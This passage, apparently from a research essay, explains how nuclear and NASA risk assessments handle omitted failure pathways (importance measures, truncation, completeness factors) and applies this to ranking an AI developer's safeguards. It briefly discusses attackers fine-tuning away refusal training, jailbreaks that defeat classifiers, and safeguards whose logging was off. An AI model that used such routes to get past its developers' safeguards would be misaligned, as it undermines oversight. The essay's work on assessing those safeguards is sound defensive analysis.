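$$FV_{\text{combined}} = \frac{0.002 \times 2 + 0.03 \times 1}{2 + 1} = 0.0113$$

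This is the same weighted average that gave the true FV in the earlier three-safeguard example, with fire as the omitted risk. The table also includes a pump that fails with probability 0.01 and plays no part in fires.

| | Internal events | Fire | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency a year | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Valve: FV | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.0113 |
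| Valve: RAW | 1.5 | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| Pump: FV | 0.006 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Pump: RAW | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The valve now exceeds both individual thresholds and moves into the higher class. If the operator had already relaxed the valve's treatment and its failure probability had tripled, the internal-events model would have shown an increase of $8 \times 10^{-8}$ a year. The true increase would have been $6.8 \times 10^{-7}$, more than eight times as large.

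The pump shows why an operator shouldn't rely on the combined figures alone. Its FV for internal events was above the threshold, but its combined FV is below it, even though the pump still contributes the same $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ a year.

The valve's class also depends on the size of the fire risk. If that risk were $1 \times 10^{-6}$ a year, with the valve still involved in 3% of it, the valve's combined FV would be 0.0033 and its RAW 1.8, both below the thresholds. The valve reaches the RAW threshold when fire risk is about $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ a year, or 8% of the internal-events figure, so omitting a risk much smaller than the modelled risk can put a component in the wrong class.

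### Working around the gaps

The rule allows an operator to sort equipment using a PRA that covers only internal events at full power, if outside experts have reviewed the PRA. But the operator must still consider the hazards and operating modes that the PRA leaves out. NEI's guideline provides a procedure for doing this, and NRC staff accepted the guideline, with some clarifications, in Regulatory Guide 1.201 (2006).

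The guideline calls for separate assessments of internal events, fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and shutdown, so that cautious estimates for external hazards don't mask components that matter for internal events. The pump in the example therefore stays in the higher class, whatever the combined figures are. The valve would also be in the higher class, because it exceeds the thresholds for both fire alone and all hazards combined. With the smaller fire risk, the expert panel could choose either class.

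Some plants have no fire PRA and instead use a screening method called Fire-Induced Vulnerability Evaluation. It identifies fires that might be serious but doesn't produce realistic frequencies, so it can't be used to calculate importance measures. NEI puts a component in the higher class if it helps control one of those fires, or if a fire that had been ruled out would count as serious without it. Similarly, plants without an earthquake PRA keep special treatment for everything on the shutdown paths they rely on after an earthquake. NRC accepts these methods because they classify components more cautiously, and it allows only as much relaxation as the analysis can support. An operator that wants to relax the treatment of more equipment therefore has a reason to build the missing PRA.

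NEI also lets operators set aside a hazard whose core damage frequency is below 1% of the internal-events figure. NUREG-1855, NRC's guidance on PRA uncertainty, offers a similar bounding analysis for known omissions. However, a hazard that adds little total risk can still affect a ranking. If fires add just under 1% and every serious fire requires the same valve to fail, that valve has a combined FV of about 0.0099 from fires alone, nearly twice the threshold. The 1% rule would still classify it as low for fire. A bound intended to protect a ranking should therefore limit the omitted risk through each component as well as the total omitted risk.

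Operators then test whether doubtful assumptions have kept components in the lower class. They set all human error probabilities high and then low, do the same for common-cause failures, and assume no equipment is out for maintenance. For fires, they also assume nobody puts them out by hand. For earthquakes, they assume similar shaking affects all the equipment in an area together. NRC says these tests are meant to address uncertainty about parameters and models, which leaves completeness uncertainty to the other checks.

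Safety-related components that still rank low get a further check that depends less on the PRA. Engineers take each accident on the plant's original list and ask what protection would remain without the component and any identical low-ranked ones. They require more protection against more frequent accidents. After an ordinary reactor shutdown, the plant needs two redundant systems or at least three separate lines of equipment. For a major loss of coolant, expected less than once in a thousand years, one redundant automatic system is enough. This check would catch the redundant pumps from the 1998 example if nothing else could do their job, even if the PRA didn't include a shared failure of the pumps.

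The operator also raises the failure probabilities of all the low-ranked components together, typically by a factor of three to five, and checks that total risk rises only a little. This partly answers Cheok and colleagues' point about groups. According to an NRC meeting transcript, the advisory committee thought an earlier draft gave a weak justification for a factor of five. Under NEI's final guideline, the risk with the factor applied must stay within NRC's limits, and the plant's monitoring must be able to detect a deterioration of that size.

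The NRC says that PRAs typically leave out common-cause failures that affect different systems, so raising the modelled probabilities can't show what would happen if relaxed treatment made such failures more likely. The agency relies on inspection and corrective action to find them instead.

Finally, the results are reviewed by a panel of at least five experts, who together must know the plant's operation, design, safety analysis, systems and PRA. They can move a component from the lower class to the higher. They can generally move one down only if its high ranking came from a sensitivity study or a hazard other than internal events, and the combined figures don't support that ranking. The panel also checks directly for missing pathways by asking whether the component's failure could start an accident that analysts had excluded as too rare, and whether emergency procedures rely on it as the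 only means of performing some action.

The panel's knowledge is still the main defence against a hazard that nobody has named. The five assessments work because engineers already know that fires and earthquakes happen, even where they haven't calculated the risk. The NRC justifies keeping several layers of protection by pointing out that some uncertainty is "unquantified and unquantifiable", which is also a reason not to base a decision on any ranking alone.

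### Applying this to AI safeguards

An AI developer could adopt some of these precautions without calculating any probabilities. For example, it could keep full requirements on every safeguard against a hazard it hasn't modelled. At the invented company described earlier, customer vetting ranked last until the risk model included attackers who fine-tune the AI to remove its refusal training. Under NEI's approach to missing PRAs, a company that knew fine-tuning was possible but hadn't estimated the risk would have kept vetting in the higher class. The approach would not have helped a company that had never thought of fine-tuning.

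Separate rankings for misuse, theft, misalignment and staff error would also suit AI, since estimates for these hazards differ greatly in quality. A safeguard that matters for one hazard would then keep its priority even if a large, doubtful estimate for another dominated the total. Developers could also copy the nuclear rule's limit on what a low rank permits. Low-ranked RISC-3 equipment stays in the plant and must still work. Removing a classifier because of its low score would go much further than the rule allows.

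Raising the failure probabilities of low-ranked safeguards is also easy, but it would not have exposed the missing fine-tuning route. Tripling vetting's failure probability raises the risk by 0.002 successful attacks a year in the company's original model and by 0.022 when the missing route is included.

The nuclear method also depends on operating data that AI developers don't have. By 2005, according to NEI, US plants had accumulated more than 2,700 reactor-years of experience. An NRC lecture gives 2015 industry figures of 214 failures in 75,452 demands on emergency diesel generators and two failures in about 16 million hours of service water pump operation. Such records let engineers estimate failure probabilities and notice when they rise. But NRC doubts that waiting for the number of failures to double is practical for very reliable parts, because they fail so rarely. AI developers can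 test a classifier many thousands of times, but the results show how it would perform against real attackers only to the extent that the test requests resemble theirs.

AI safeguards can also get worse much faster than mechanical parts. A factor of three to five may be cautious for pumps that wear gradually, since staff would probably notice and repair them before they all became that unreliable. A new jailbreak could raise the miss rate of the company's classifier from 2% to nearly 100% in a day, a factor of about fifty. A developer would do better to test what happens if each low-ranked safeguard fails completely, both alone and together with others that the same jailbreak might defeat.

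A nuclear plant keeps much the same design for decades. The eCFR text requires operators to review changes to the plant and new operating experience at least once every two refuelling outages, usually every three or four years. AI developers may replace a model several times in that period. Google DeepMind limited its scheming case to immediate successors within four months, and a ranking of safeguards would probably need a similarly short time limit.

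The greatest difference is that attackers, unlike fires, can seek out a safeguard that a company has neglected. This can make a ranking unsafe even if the model includes every pathway. If the invented company's attackers switch to the easiest route, tripling vetting's failure probability raises the risk from 0.006 to 0.018 attacks a year. That increase is six times the one in the company's original model, even though no route is missing.

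## A reactor cooling system with its shared failures left out

Nuclear regulators allow for missing risks without knowing how much those risks would change the results. One way to find out is to take a model that is treated as complete, delete part of it and compare the results. Zhu's MIT doctoral thesis, *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2004), does this for several small systems and part of a reactor.

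Zhu's simplest example is a system with four components. It fails if component 3 or component 4 fails, or if components 1 and 2 both fail. The failure probabilities are 0.001 for components 1 and 2, 0.006 for component 3 and 0.008 for component 4. To save money, the operator is considering less frequent inspections, which would either quadruple component 2's failure probability or double component 3's. Zhu calculates the effect of each change with the full model, then with a model that omits component 1, in which component 2's failure alone causes the system to fail.

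| Model | Risk now | Component 2 fails four times as often | Component 3 fails twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.014001 | 0.014004 | 0.020001 |
| Without component 1 | 0.015000 | 0.018000 | 0.021000 |

Leaving out component 1 raises the computed risk by only 7%, and the estimated effect of the change to component 3 stays at 0.006. But the estimated effect of the change to component 2 rises to 0.003, a thousand times the true figure. This problem doesn't show up in the usual importance measures. In the complete model, component 1 has an FV of 0.00007 and a RAW of 1.07, far below the thresholds of 0.005 and 2 that NEI uses for individual components.

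### Two measures of an omission

Zhu proposes two measures of how much an omission matters. Risk significance (RS) is the percentage change in computed risk when the analyst leaves out event $i$. Risk change significance (RCS) does the same for the estimated effect of a proposed change, $\Delta R$:

$$RS_i = \frac{R_{\text{without } i} - R}{R} \qquad\qquad RCS_i = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{without } i} - \Delta R}{R}$$

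Component 1 has an RS of 7%. Its RCS is 21% for the change to component 2 and zero for the change to component 3, so the same omission can be serious for one decision and irrelevant to another. Zhu therefore argues that nobody can judge whether a risk model is good enough without knowing which decision it has to support.

RCS can make a large error look small because it divides by the total risk rather than by the true effect of the change. The 21% here represents a thousandfold overestimate. When the true effect is small, even an RCS of a fraction of a percent can mean that the estimate is badly wrong.

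The direction of the error depends on the gate. Leaving an event out from under an OR gate removes one way for the harm to happen, which lowers the computed risk. Leaving one out from under an AND gate removes a barrier. The model then treats that barrier as having failed already, and the computed risk goes up. For independent events, this connects RS to the familiar measures:

$$RS_i = -FV_i \;\text{ (OR gate)} \qquad\qquad RS_i = RAW_i - 1 \;\text{ (AND gate)}$$

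When an event sits under both kinds of gate, the analyst has no such shortcut and has to work out the minimal cut sets again.

Leaving a pathway out of a safety case makes it too optimistic. The invented AI company with three safeguards has a modelled risk of 0.003 successful attacks a year. If the risk model left out attackers who pose as business customers, that figure would drop to 0.002, an RS of −33%. Leaving out a safeguard makes the case too pessimistic. If the model included those attackers but left out the classifier on the chat window, the figure would rise to 0.101, an RS of 32.7 (3,270%), which is one less than the classifier's RAW of 33.7.

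Pessimism in a model also distorts rankings. When component 1 is missing from Zhu's four-component model, component 2's FV rises from 0.00007 to 0.067, and an operator might spend money on a part that hardly matters. Leaving out a barrier exaggerates the effect of weakening the other barriers on the same route, but the model shows no effect from weakening the missing barrier itself.

### Three pumps and a longer outage

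Zhu's main case is the component cooling water system of a pressurised water reactor. Its pumps send water round a closed loop, which carries heat from plant equipment to a separate saltwater system. Two pumps run while a third stands by, and staff rotate them every week. In the model, the plant loses cooling water if all three pumps are out of action, or if a running pump fails and a discharge valve fails to close. A loss of cooling water damages the core with probability 0.017. All other causes of core damage have a combined frequency of $5.43 \times 10^{-5}$ a year.

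The operator wants to let a pump stay out of service for up to 100 hours instead of 25. A longer outage gives the remaining pumps more time to fail before the third one returns.

Six of the 19 basic events in the fault tree are common-cause failures of two or three pumps. An analyst might well leave them out. A running pump has about a 10% chance of failing on its own during a year, whereas the chance of a common cause disabling all three is about 3 in a million. Zhu calculated the four measures for every event, including these:

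| Event | FV | RAW | RS | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge valve fails to close | 0.62 | 1,890 | 1,890 | 0 |
| Pump 2 fails while pump 1 is out | 0.0051 | 30.5 | 29.5 | 81.4 |
| Common cause disables all three pumps | 0.059 | 18,200 | −0.059 | 0 |
| Common cause disables pumps 1 and 2 | 0.0071 | 293 | −0.0071 | −0.020 |
| Common cause disables pumps 1 and 3 | 0.0001 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| Common cause disables pumps 2 and 3 | 0.0001 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 9.4 |

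These values are too large as measures of core damage, because they seem to leave out the 0.017 chance that losing cooling water damages the core. Multiplying FV, RS, RCS and RAW − 1 by 0.017 would correct this without changing the order of the events.

The common-cause failure of all three pumps has the highest RAW of any event in the tree, but its RCS is zero. A longer outage doesn't make it more likely, so leaving it out doesn't affect the estimated change. The last two events in the table look unimportant by the usual measures, ranking tenth on FV and eighth on RAW, but they tie for second on RCS.

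Their high RCS comes from the AND gate. The common-cause failure of pumps 1 and 3 causes a loss of cooling water only if pump 2 also fails. When Zhu deletes only the common-cause failure, the model loses all cooling whenever pump 2 fails. Lengthening the outage makes pump 2 about four times as likely to fail, so the computed effect of the change is far too large.

An analyst who ignored common causes would probably not make this mistake. They would leave out the whole combination, including pump 2's failure, and the computed risk would fall. That is what happens when Zhu removes all six common-cause failures from the tree. For this test, Zhu assumes that decision makers will accept an error of 10% in core damage frequency and 0.15% in the estimated change:

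| Events left out | Expected error in core damage frequency | Expected error in the change | Confidence that the error in the change is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six common-cause failures | −0.19% | −0.29% | 26% |
| Four, after restoring the last two in the table above | −0.16% | −0.14% | 93% |

Without the six events, the model easily passes the test for total risk but fails the test for the proposed change. Restoring two events with low FV and RAW brings the expected error within the limit. Zhu concludes that these two are essential for judging the longer outage, although most analysts would probably have dismissed them.

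However, the cut sets and probabilities in the thesis don't reproduce this improvement. With those figures, the longer outage adds about $5.3 \times 10^{-6}$ losses of cooling water a year. The six common-cause failures account for about a fifth of that increase, and nearly all of that fifth comes from pumps 1 and 2 failing together while pump 3 is in maintenance. The two events Zhu restored contribute only about 2% of the missing fifth.

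Zhu's broader point still holds, because the event that matters also has low scores. With the 0.017 included, the common-cause failure of pumps 1 and 2 has an FV of 0.0001 and a RAW of about 6, below NEI's threshold of 20 for common-cause failures. Leaving out all six events lowers the computed core damage frequency by only about 0.1%, which few reviewers would notice, but it also leaves out a fifth of the effect of the change they have to approve. An AI developer could make the same mistake by checking that a weakness shared by two safeguards adds little to current risk, then using a model that omits it to decide whether to relax one of them.

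The case also shows that RS and RCS depend on how the analyst draws the tree. The common-cause failures of pumps 1 and 2 and of pumps 1 and 3 are the same kind of event, but one has a negative RS and the other a positive one because they sit under different gates. A more useful test would leave out whole pathways, as an analyst who had overlooked them would. *The Evaluation of the Adequacy of PRA Results for Risk-informed Decision Makings*, which Kang and Jae presented to the Korean Nuclear Society in 2007, describes Zhu's measures and this case but doesn't test the measures on another system.

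### Truncation

Some omissions come from the software. A large plant model has too many minimal cut sets to list, so programs discard those with a probability below some cutoff, a practice engineers call truncation. *A Truncation Methodology for Evaluating Large Fault Trees* (Modarres and Dezfuli, 1984) already described neglecting small cut sets as the usual practice. Discarding a cut set removes a pathway, so truncation on its own makes the computed risk too low.

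According to Zhu, NRC guidance suggests a cutoff that keeps at least 95% of the core damage frequency. A cutoff can meet this standard and still distort the ranking of components. One of Zhu's examples has three cut sets, with probabilities of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. A cutoff of $10^{-4}$ removes the two smaller ones and loses only 2.4% of the risk, which Zhu considers acceptable. Both of the discarded cut sets contain component 3, which has an FV of 0.024 and a RAW of about 25 in the full model. After truncation, its FV is 0 and its RAW is 1, the same as for a component that has no effect on risk.

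Uncertainty about the probabilities can make the loss much larger. With the cutoff raised to $5 \times 10^{-4}$, the loss is still 2.4% under the best estimates. When Zhu drew the failure probabilities from distributions instead, the expected loss was 29%, because the largest cut set sometimes fell below the cutoff too.

Many small omissions can also add up. Epstein and Rauzy, in *Can We Trust PSA?*, imagine a program that keeps a thousand cut sets with a probability of $10^{-9}$ each and discards a million with a probability of $10^{-11}$ each. The discarded cut sets carry ten times as much risk as the ones it keeps. (PSA, or probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA.)

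To measure such errors on a real model, Epstein and Rauzy needed an exact answer to compare against. They used binary decision diagrams, which represent the whole fault tree as a series of yes-or-no questions about its basic events. A program can calculate the exact probability from such a diagram without listing or discarding cut sets, but the diagrams can need an enormous amount of memory. Epstein and Rauzy found a way to use them for all 181 accident sequences in a large nuclear model.

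Epstein summarized the results for a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (NRC, *Official Transcript of Proceedings*, 2007). The model covered the loss of outside electrical power at a Japanese plant. The usual cut-set method gave frequencies that were too low for 53 sequences and too high for the other 128, and it put the sequences in a different order. In nine cases, the frequency was 50% to 100% too low.

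Truncation explains some of the low figures, and adding the probabilities of cut sets without subtracting their overlaps explains some of the high ones. Epstein and Rauzy give the example of a system that fails when any three of its six components fail, each with probability 0.1. Adding the 20 cut sets gives 0.02, but the exact probability is 0.0159. The method also has trouble with sequences in which some safety systems work, because minimal cut sets list only failures.

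The effect on importance measures was smaller in this model, though Epstein and Rauzy still found errors in the ranking of components. Epstein told the subcommittee that some plant models gave "terrible importance results" with cut sets while others showed no difference, and that he wasn't sure why. He also described a doctoral thesis on a French reference model, in which a cutoff good enough for core damage frequency could still produce importance values and rankings that changed with each new cutoff.

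The subcommittee wasn't entirely persuaded. George Apostolakis, its chairman, asked whether the top 100 cut sets weren't what he really cared about, and Epstein thought they probably were. John Stetkar, another member, asked whether the sequences with the largest errors were extremely rare, close to the cutoff. Epstein couldn't remember and referred him to the paper. The answer matters because a threefold error in a negligible sequence affects no decision. Epstein and Rauzy warn against drawing definite conclusions from one model, but think one is enough to "ring the alarm bell".

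*Analytical Solutions of Linked Fault Tree Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (Nusbaumer, 2007) later solved a model of the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland more exactly, without truncation. But cut sets remain in general use, and *Cut Set Analysis* (Weglian, 2026), a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute, teaches engineers to calculate importance measures from them. *Application of Binary Decision Diagram Approach for Fault Tree Quantification* (Boufenar and Merrouche, 2025) calls the method "fully sufficient" in most cases but says that analysts may need something more accurate when many events are likely, as in a strong earthquake.

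AI safeguards may well resemble the earthquake case. Epstein and Rauzy advise against the usual approximations when failure probabilities are above about 0.01, and a safeguard that fails one time in ten or twenty is well above that. The fault trees in this field are small enough to solve exactly, so developers have little reason to approximate. But they can still truncate by hand if they dismiss many unlikely attacks one at a time without adding up their risk.

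### Omissions that nobody has recognised

All these measurements require knowing what is missing. Zhu assumes that the analysts have already identified every important contributor and left some out only because they seemed rare or insignificant. Under that assumption, RS and RCS help the analyst decide which to put back. An AI developer could similarly use them to check whether it can safely ignore a known route, such as misuse by its own staff, in a particular decision.

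Zhu also tries to calculate RS from the incomplete model alone, which would be more useful to a reviewer. This works only in special cases, such as when the missing event belongs under the same gates as one already in the model. Even then, the analyst has to know where the event belongs and how likely it is. For contributors that nobody has recognised, Zhu considers the effect impossible to quantify and leaves the problem to future work. Deleting known events can't show how much to allow for unknown causes, so an analyst who wants to allow for them needs evidence from outside the model.

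Even known omissions can be very large. Zhu reports that earthquakes account for 57% of the core damage frequency in one US plant's assessment. Many assessments cover only full-power operation, but in another set of US figures, 37% of the risk arises outside it, mostly while the reactor is shut down or refuelling.

Operating experience can expose some omissions that analysts haven't recognised. Zhu cites Karl Fleming's finding that existing plant assessments left out as many as 20% of the events in the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which examines incidents that might have led to core damage at working reactors. The comparison starts from incidents that have already happened, so it doesn't depend on analysts having thought of them.

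## The Space Shuttle: estimating the risk nobody had listed

The Space Shuttle's accident record gives one estimate of how much risk an assessment can miss. NASA first launched the Shuttle, a reusable crewed spacecraft, in April 1981. Challenger was destroyed 73 seconds into the 25th flight, in January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003. After 30 years of flights, NASA analysts calculated how dangerous the early flights had been.

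At the first launch, NASA told the public that the Shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. A collectSPACE account of the later study reports that managers estimated the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000, while engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100. NASA (2014) lists two contractors' estimates in the second volume of its *System Safety Handbook*. In 1982, J. H. Wiggins Co. relied on engineering judgement and put the chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, R. K. Weatherwax relied more on data and estimated it at about 1 in 35.

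NASA had little interest in such calculations at the time. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything".

### Reconstructing the early risk

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) started from the PRA that NASA was using at the end of the programme, which included what investigators had learned from both accidents. She adjusted it to match the Shuttle's design at earlier milestones and calculated the risk at each. For the first flight, she calculated a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew, which is 83 times the higher end of the Wiggins estimate.

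This figure relies on knowledge that nobody had in 1981. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, tried to estimate what a detailed PRA would have shown without that knowledge. Benjamin took Hamlin's list of accident scenarios for the first flight and replaced the probabilities of two of them, debris strikes during ascent and catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor, with the much lower ones from the latest model. This reduced the estimated risk from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42, a drop of about 70%.

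The NASA handbook by Dezfuli's team repeats the comparison for later flights. The actual risk was about five times the known risk just before Challenger's last flight, and about three times the known risk before the 87th flight.

The known-risk figures are reconstructions that assume early analysts would have rated the two hazards as low as later analysts did after years of redesign. This seems a reasonable guess given Weatherwax's estimate of 1 in 35, but only one early estimate came that close.

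Benjamin also lowered the probabilities of the two scenarios without deleting them. NASA likewise refers to "unknown and underappreciated" risks. The factor of five therefore includes both pathways that nobody had listed and listed pathways whose probability analysts had underestimated, and the sources don't separate the two.

The number of accidents cannot confirm the factor either. The chance of exactly one loss in 25 flights was 0.20 if the risk was 1 in 10 per flight, and 0.31 if it was 1 in 50. The evidence for the higher risk comes mainly from what investigators learned about the causes.

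Both accidents began in one part of the vehicle and destroyed another. On Challenger, hot gas leaked past a seal in a rocket motor and struck the external fuel tank. On Columbia, foam from the external tank hit the wing and made a hole that let in hot gas on re-entry. Benjamin and his co-authors point out that testing subsystems separately tends not to reveal such interactions, and that engineers can't afford enough tests of the whole vehicle to find the rare ones.

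Hamlin found that the risk fell little over the first 25 flights, then dropped sharply once accidents had exposed the main causes. By NASA's figures, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, and stronger protection for the boosters' nose caps cut it by another 53%. The risk then rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, because the change unexpectedly increased the number of debris strikes. Vent holes in the foam brought the risk down again.

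### From one multiplier to many

Benjamin and colleagues looked for similar ratios elsewhere. They estimated that total risk was initially about 10 times known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets and 3 times for the American Atlas. They also compared the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 PRA that predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, with the worldwide record of three in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate. That comparison rests on only three accidents, and one of them, Chernobyl, involved a Soviet reactor, while the study had assessed American ones.

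NASA turned these ratios into suggested multipliers for known risk. The multiplier is about 2 for a new system built with familiar technology under little time pressure, about 5 for new technology built under significant time pressure at an organisation that values cost or schedule at least as much as safety, and about 10 under extreme pressure. NASA says it offers the example to illustrate a way of thinking, not to argue for particular values. That caution is justified, because Benjamin and colleagues describe total and known risk as roughly equal for the Delta rocket but also cite that rocket to support a multiplier of 2.

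NASA uses the multipliers to set targets. If the total risk must stay below 0.01 and the multiplier is 5, the known risk must stay below 0.002. Applying one multiplier to all the known risk may correct an optimistic total, but it can't correct a ranking, because every safeguard keeps the same share of the risk. To change the order, an analyst needs to judge which parts of the system have the most missing risk.

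*A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) provides a way to include that judgement. Wherever a fault tree breaks an event into causes, the method adds another branch under an OR gate for causes that nobody has identified. This residual pathway has no components to analyse, so its probability has to come from a separate belief about how often the whole event happens, whatever the cause.

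Let $P_K$ be the probability of failure from known causes, $P_U$ from unknown causes and $P_T$ from any cause. If the two kinds of failure are independent, then

$$P_T = P_K + P_U - P_K P_U \qquad\qquad P_U = \frac{P_T - P_K}{1 - P_K}$$

The completeness factor is the fraction of the total that the analysis has found:

$$C_A = \frac{P_K}{P_T}$$

It is the inverse of NASA's multiplier, so the Shuttle's known risk had a completeness of about 0.2 before the Challenger accident.

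In Everett and Dezfuli's example, the mean probability is 0.1 for known causes and 0.3 for the total. The formula gives $0.2/0.9 = 0.22$ for unknown causes. Everett and Dezfuli use probability distributions instead of single values, with standard deviations of 0.05 for known causes and 0.1 for the total. Their simulation of 10,000 trials gives a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.07 for unknown causes.

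### Updating the estimate

The belief about total risk should change once the PRA is finished, because the PRA is evidence about it. Everett and Dezfuli use Bayes' theorem to make the change. Experts first state how likely they think each value of total risk is, and how complete they expect the analysis to be. For any pair of values, the PRA should find a known risk of about $C_A P_T$. A total of 0.3 and a completeness of 0.3, for example, predict that the PRA will find 0.09. The analyst gives more weight to totals that predict the actual result well, after averaging over the possible values of completeness:

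$$f(P_T \mid \text{PRA}) \;\propto\; f(P_T) \int L(\text{PRA} \mid C_A P_T)\, f(C_A)\, dC_A$$

Here $f$ is a probability density and $L$ is the likelihood of the PRA's result. Everett and Dezfuli give completeness a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With the same inputs as before, the updated total has a mean of about 0.32 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. The PRA's result was almost exactly what the experts' beliefs implied, so the update reduced the uncertainty without changing the estimate much.

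If the PRA had found a known risk of only 0.02, the updated mean would be about 0.15, whereas an ordinary PRA would report 0.02. The low result is partly evidence that the system is safe and partly evidence that the analysis missed more than expected.

Everett and Dezfuli make the method overconfident by treating the distribution of known risk as 100 separate samples and counting each as evidence. All 100 come from the same PRA, so together they provide little more information than one would.

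### Completeness and the ranking

Everett and Dezfuli suggest that the subsystems with the most total risk may differ from those with the most known risk, but they don't work through an example. Suppose a system fails if either subsystem X or subsystem Y fails. Analysts have studied X for years and believe they have found 90% of its risk. Y is new, and they believe they have found only 20% of Y's risk.

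| | Known risk | Completeness | Unknown risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsystem X | 0.020 | 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Subsystem Y | 0.010 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.050 |

X ranks first on known risk, but Y has more than twice as much total risk as X. Adding the unknown causes lowers X's FV from 0.67 to 0.31 and raises Y's from 0.34 to 0.70.

X has twice as much known risk as Y, so Y ranks first only if the analysis of X is more than twice as complete as the analysis of Y. If X's completeness factor is 0.9, Y's must be below 0.45. If analysts had found half of Y's risk, its total would be 0.02 and X would still rank first.

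The operator can use the new ranking, which puts Y first, to decide where to search and test. Everett and Dezfuli likewise propose directing resources to the parts of a system that seem to contain the most unknown causes. Engineers shouldn't necessarily start repairs with Y, because fixing every known fault there would lower its risk by only about 0.01, compared with about 0.02 for X.

### Independent causes and correlated estimates

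Everett and Dezfuli assume that known and unknown causes act independently, because engineers understand the known ones well and anything they have missed is probably unrelated. In their example, they also assume that $P_K$ and $P_U$ are totally correlated. These assumptions are compatible because the first concerns failures and the second concerns what analysts believe about the probabilities of those failures. For instance, a careless organisation might make both kinds of failure more likely without either causing the other.

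Benjamin and colleagues have some evidence that a safeguard added for one risk can also reduce others. After Columbia, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage. The inspections also protected against damage from micrometeoroids and orbital debris. Benjamin and colleagues argue that such broad measures reduce known and unknown risks together, whereas a narrow fix for one scenario would not.

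In the numerical example, treating $P_K$ and $P_U$ as uncorrelated would leave the mean for unknown causes at about 0.22 but raise the standard deviation from 0.07 to 0.10. Everett and Dezfuli do not include the general calculation, which allows for partial correlation.

Dependence between subsystems could raise the risk much more. Suppose Y has a backup with the same known and total risk, and the system fails only if both do. Known causes alone give a failure probability of $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. Adding separate unknown causes to each raises it to $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. But if one unknown cause disables both, the probability is about 0.04, sixteen times that with separate causes.

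An analyst could account for accidents like Challenger and Columbia, in which one part damages another, by adding a branch for unknown causes at the level of the whole system. Everett and Dezfuli permit branches at several levels. This branch improves the estimate of total risk, but it doesn't help rank the subsystems because it doesn't belong to any one of them.

### Where the estimate of total risk comes from

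The method uses a belief about how much risk the analysis has missed, instead of assuming that it has missed none. Everett and Dezfuli think engineers usually have grounds for such a belief. They note that launch vehicles have historically had failure rates no lower than about 1 in 200, so few people should believe that a new design will fail less than once in 500 launches.

Such a record could have helped with the Shuttle. NASA counts 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or about 1 in 11. That is much closer to Hamlin's 1 in 12 than the Wiggins estimate. The match is partly luck, because the total includes uncrewed rockets and launches after 1981. Even so, someone who knew only how often rockets failed would have had good reason to doubt an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

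Everett and Dezfuli go further and say that anyone without a belief about total risk has no grounds for suspecting unknown causes. This seems too strong, because a reviewer who finds several missing pathways in a week has good reason to expect more, even if nobody can say how likely the harm is.

Successful operation is also evidence against common unknown causes, though Everett and Dezfuli say it has little or no effect on an ordinary PRA. But the Shuttle's first 24 safe flights would have been misleading. That run was nearly eight times as likely if the risk per flight was 1 in 50 as if it was 1 in 10, and the reconstruction favours 1 in 10.

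The method is also demanding, because analysts must form a belief about the total probability of every event in the tree and the completeness of every breakdown into causes. Everett and Dezfuli reply that an ordinary PRA avoids this work only by setting every completeness factor to 1, the most optimistic value. They would rather start with "non-informative priors", which favour no particular value, and then update them with expert opinion, tests and the histories of similar systems.

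That default has problems too. If every value of total risk and completeness between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the updated totals are about 0.25 for X and 0.21 for Y. Both are implausibly high for subsystems with known risks of 0.02 and 0.01, and X ranks first again. A default applied equally to every subsystem can't show which analysis is less complete, so the new ranking is only as reliable as the evidence about how complete each analysis is.

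### What could play this role for AI

An AI developer has no record comparable to the 4,378 launches. For the worst harms in a safety case, such as an attack that kills thousands, there may be no past cases to estimate the total risk from. NASA's multipliers are a poor substitute, even if AI development also involves new technology and time pressure, because NASA restricts them to known risks from a full-scope PRA, checked against similar systems with long operating records.

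A developer could more easily estimate completeness from smaller failures. Each time someone gets past a safeguard or finds one switched off, staff could record whether the current safety case had listed that route, much as Karl Fleming did with incidents at nuclear plants. They should also record which safeguards each unlisted route bypassed or defeated, since a single completeness figure for the whole system can't change how the safeguards rank.

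Suppose a developer logs 20 failures in one part of its system and finds that the safety case had listed the routes behind 8 of them. That suggests a completeness of 0.4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.64. If this part were subsystem Y, the interval would include the tipping point of 0.45, so the developer still wouldn't know whether X or Y should come first.

The count also gives a trivial failure the same weight as a nearly disastrous one, and it includes only failures that somebody noticed. A log that relied on Anthropic's classifiers would have missed the gap on the company's contractor platforms, because the classifiers' logging was off there too. The estimate of completeness would then have been too high.

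## Experiments on whether readers notice missing branches

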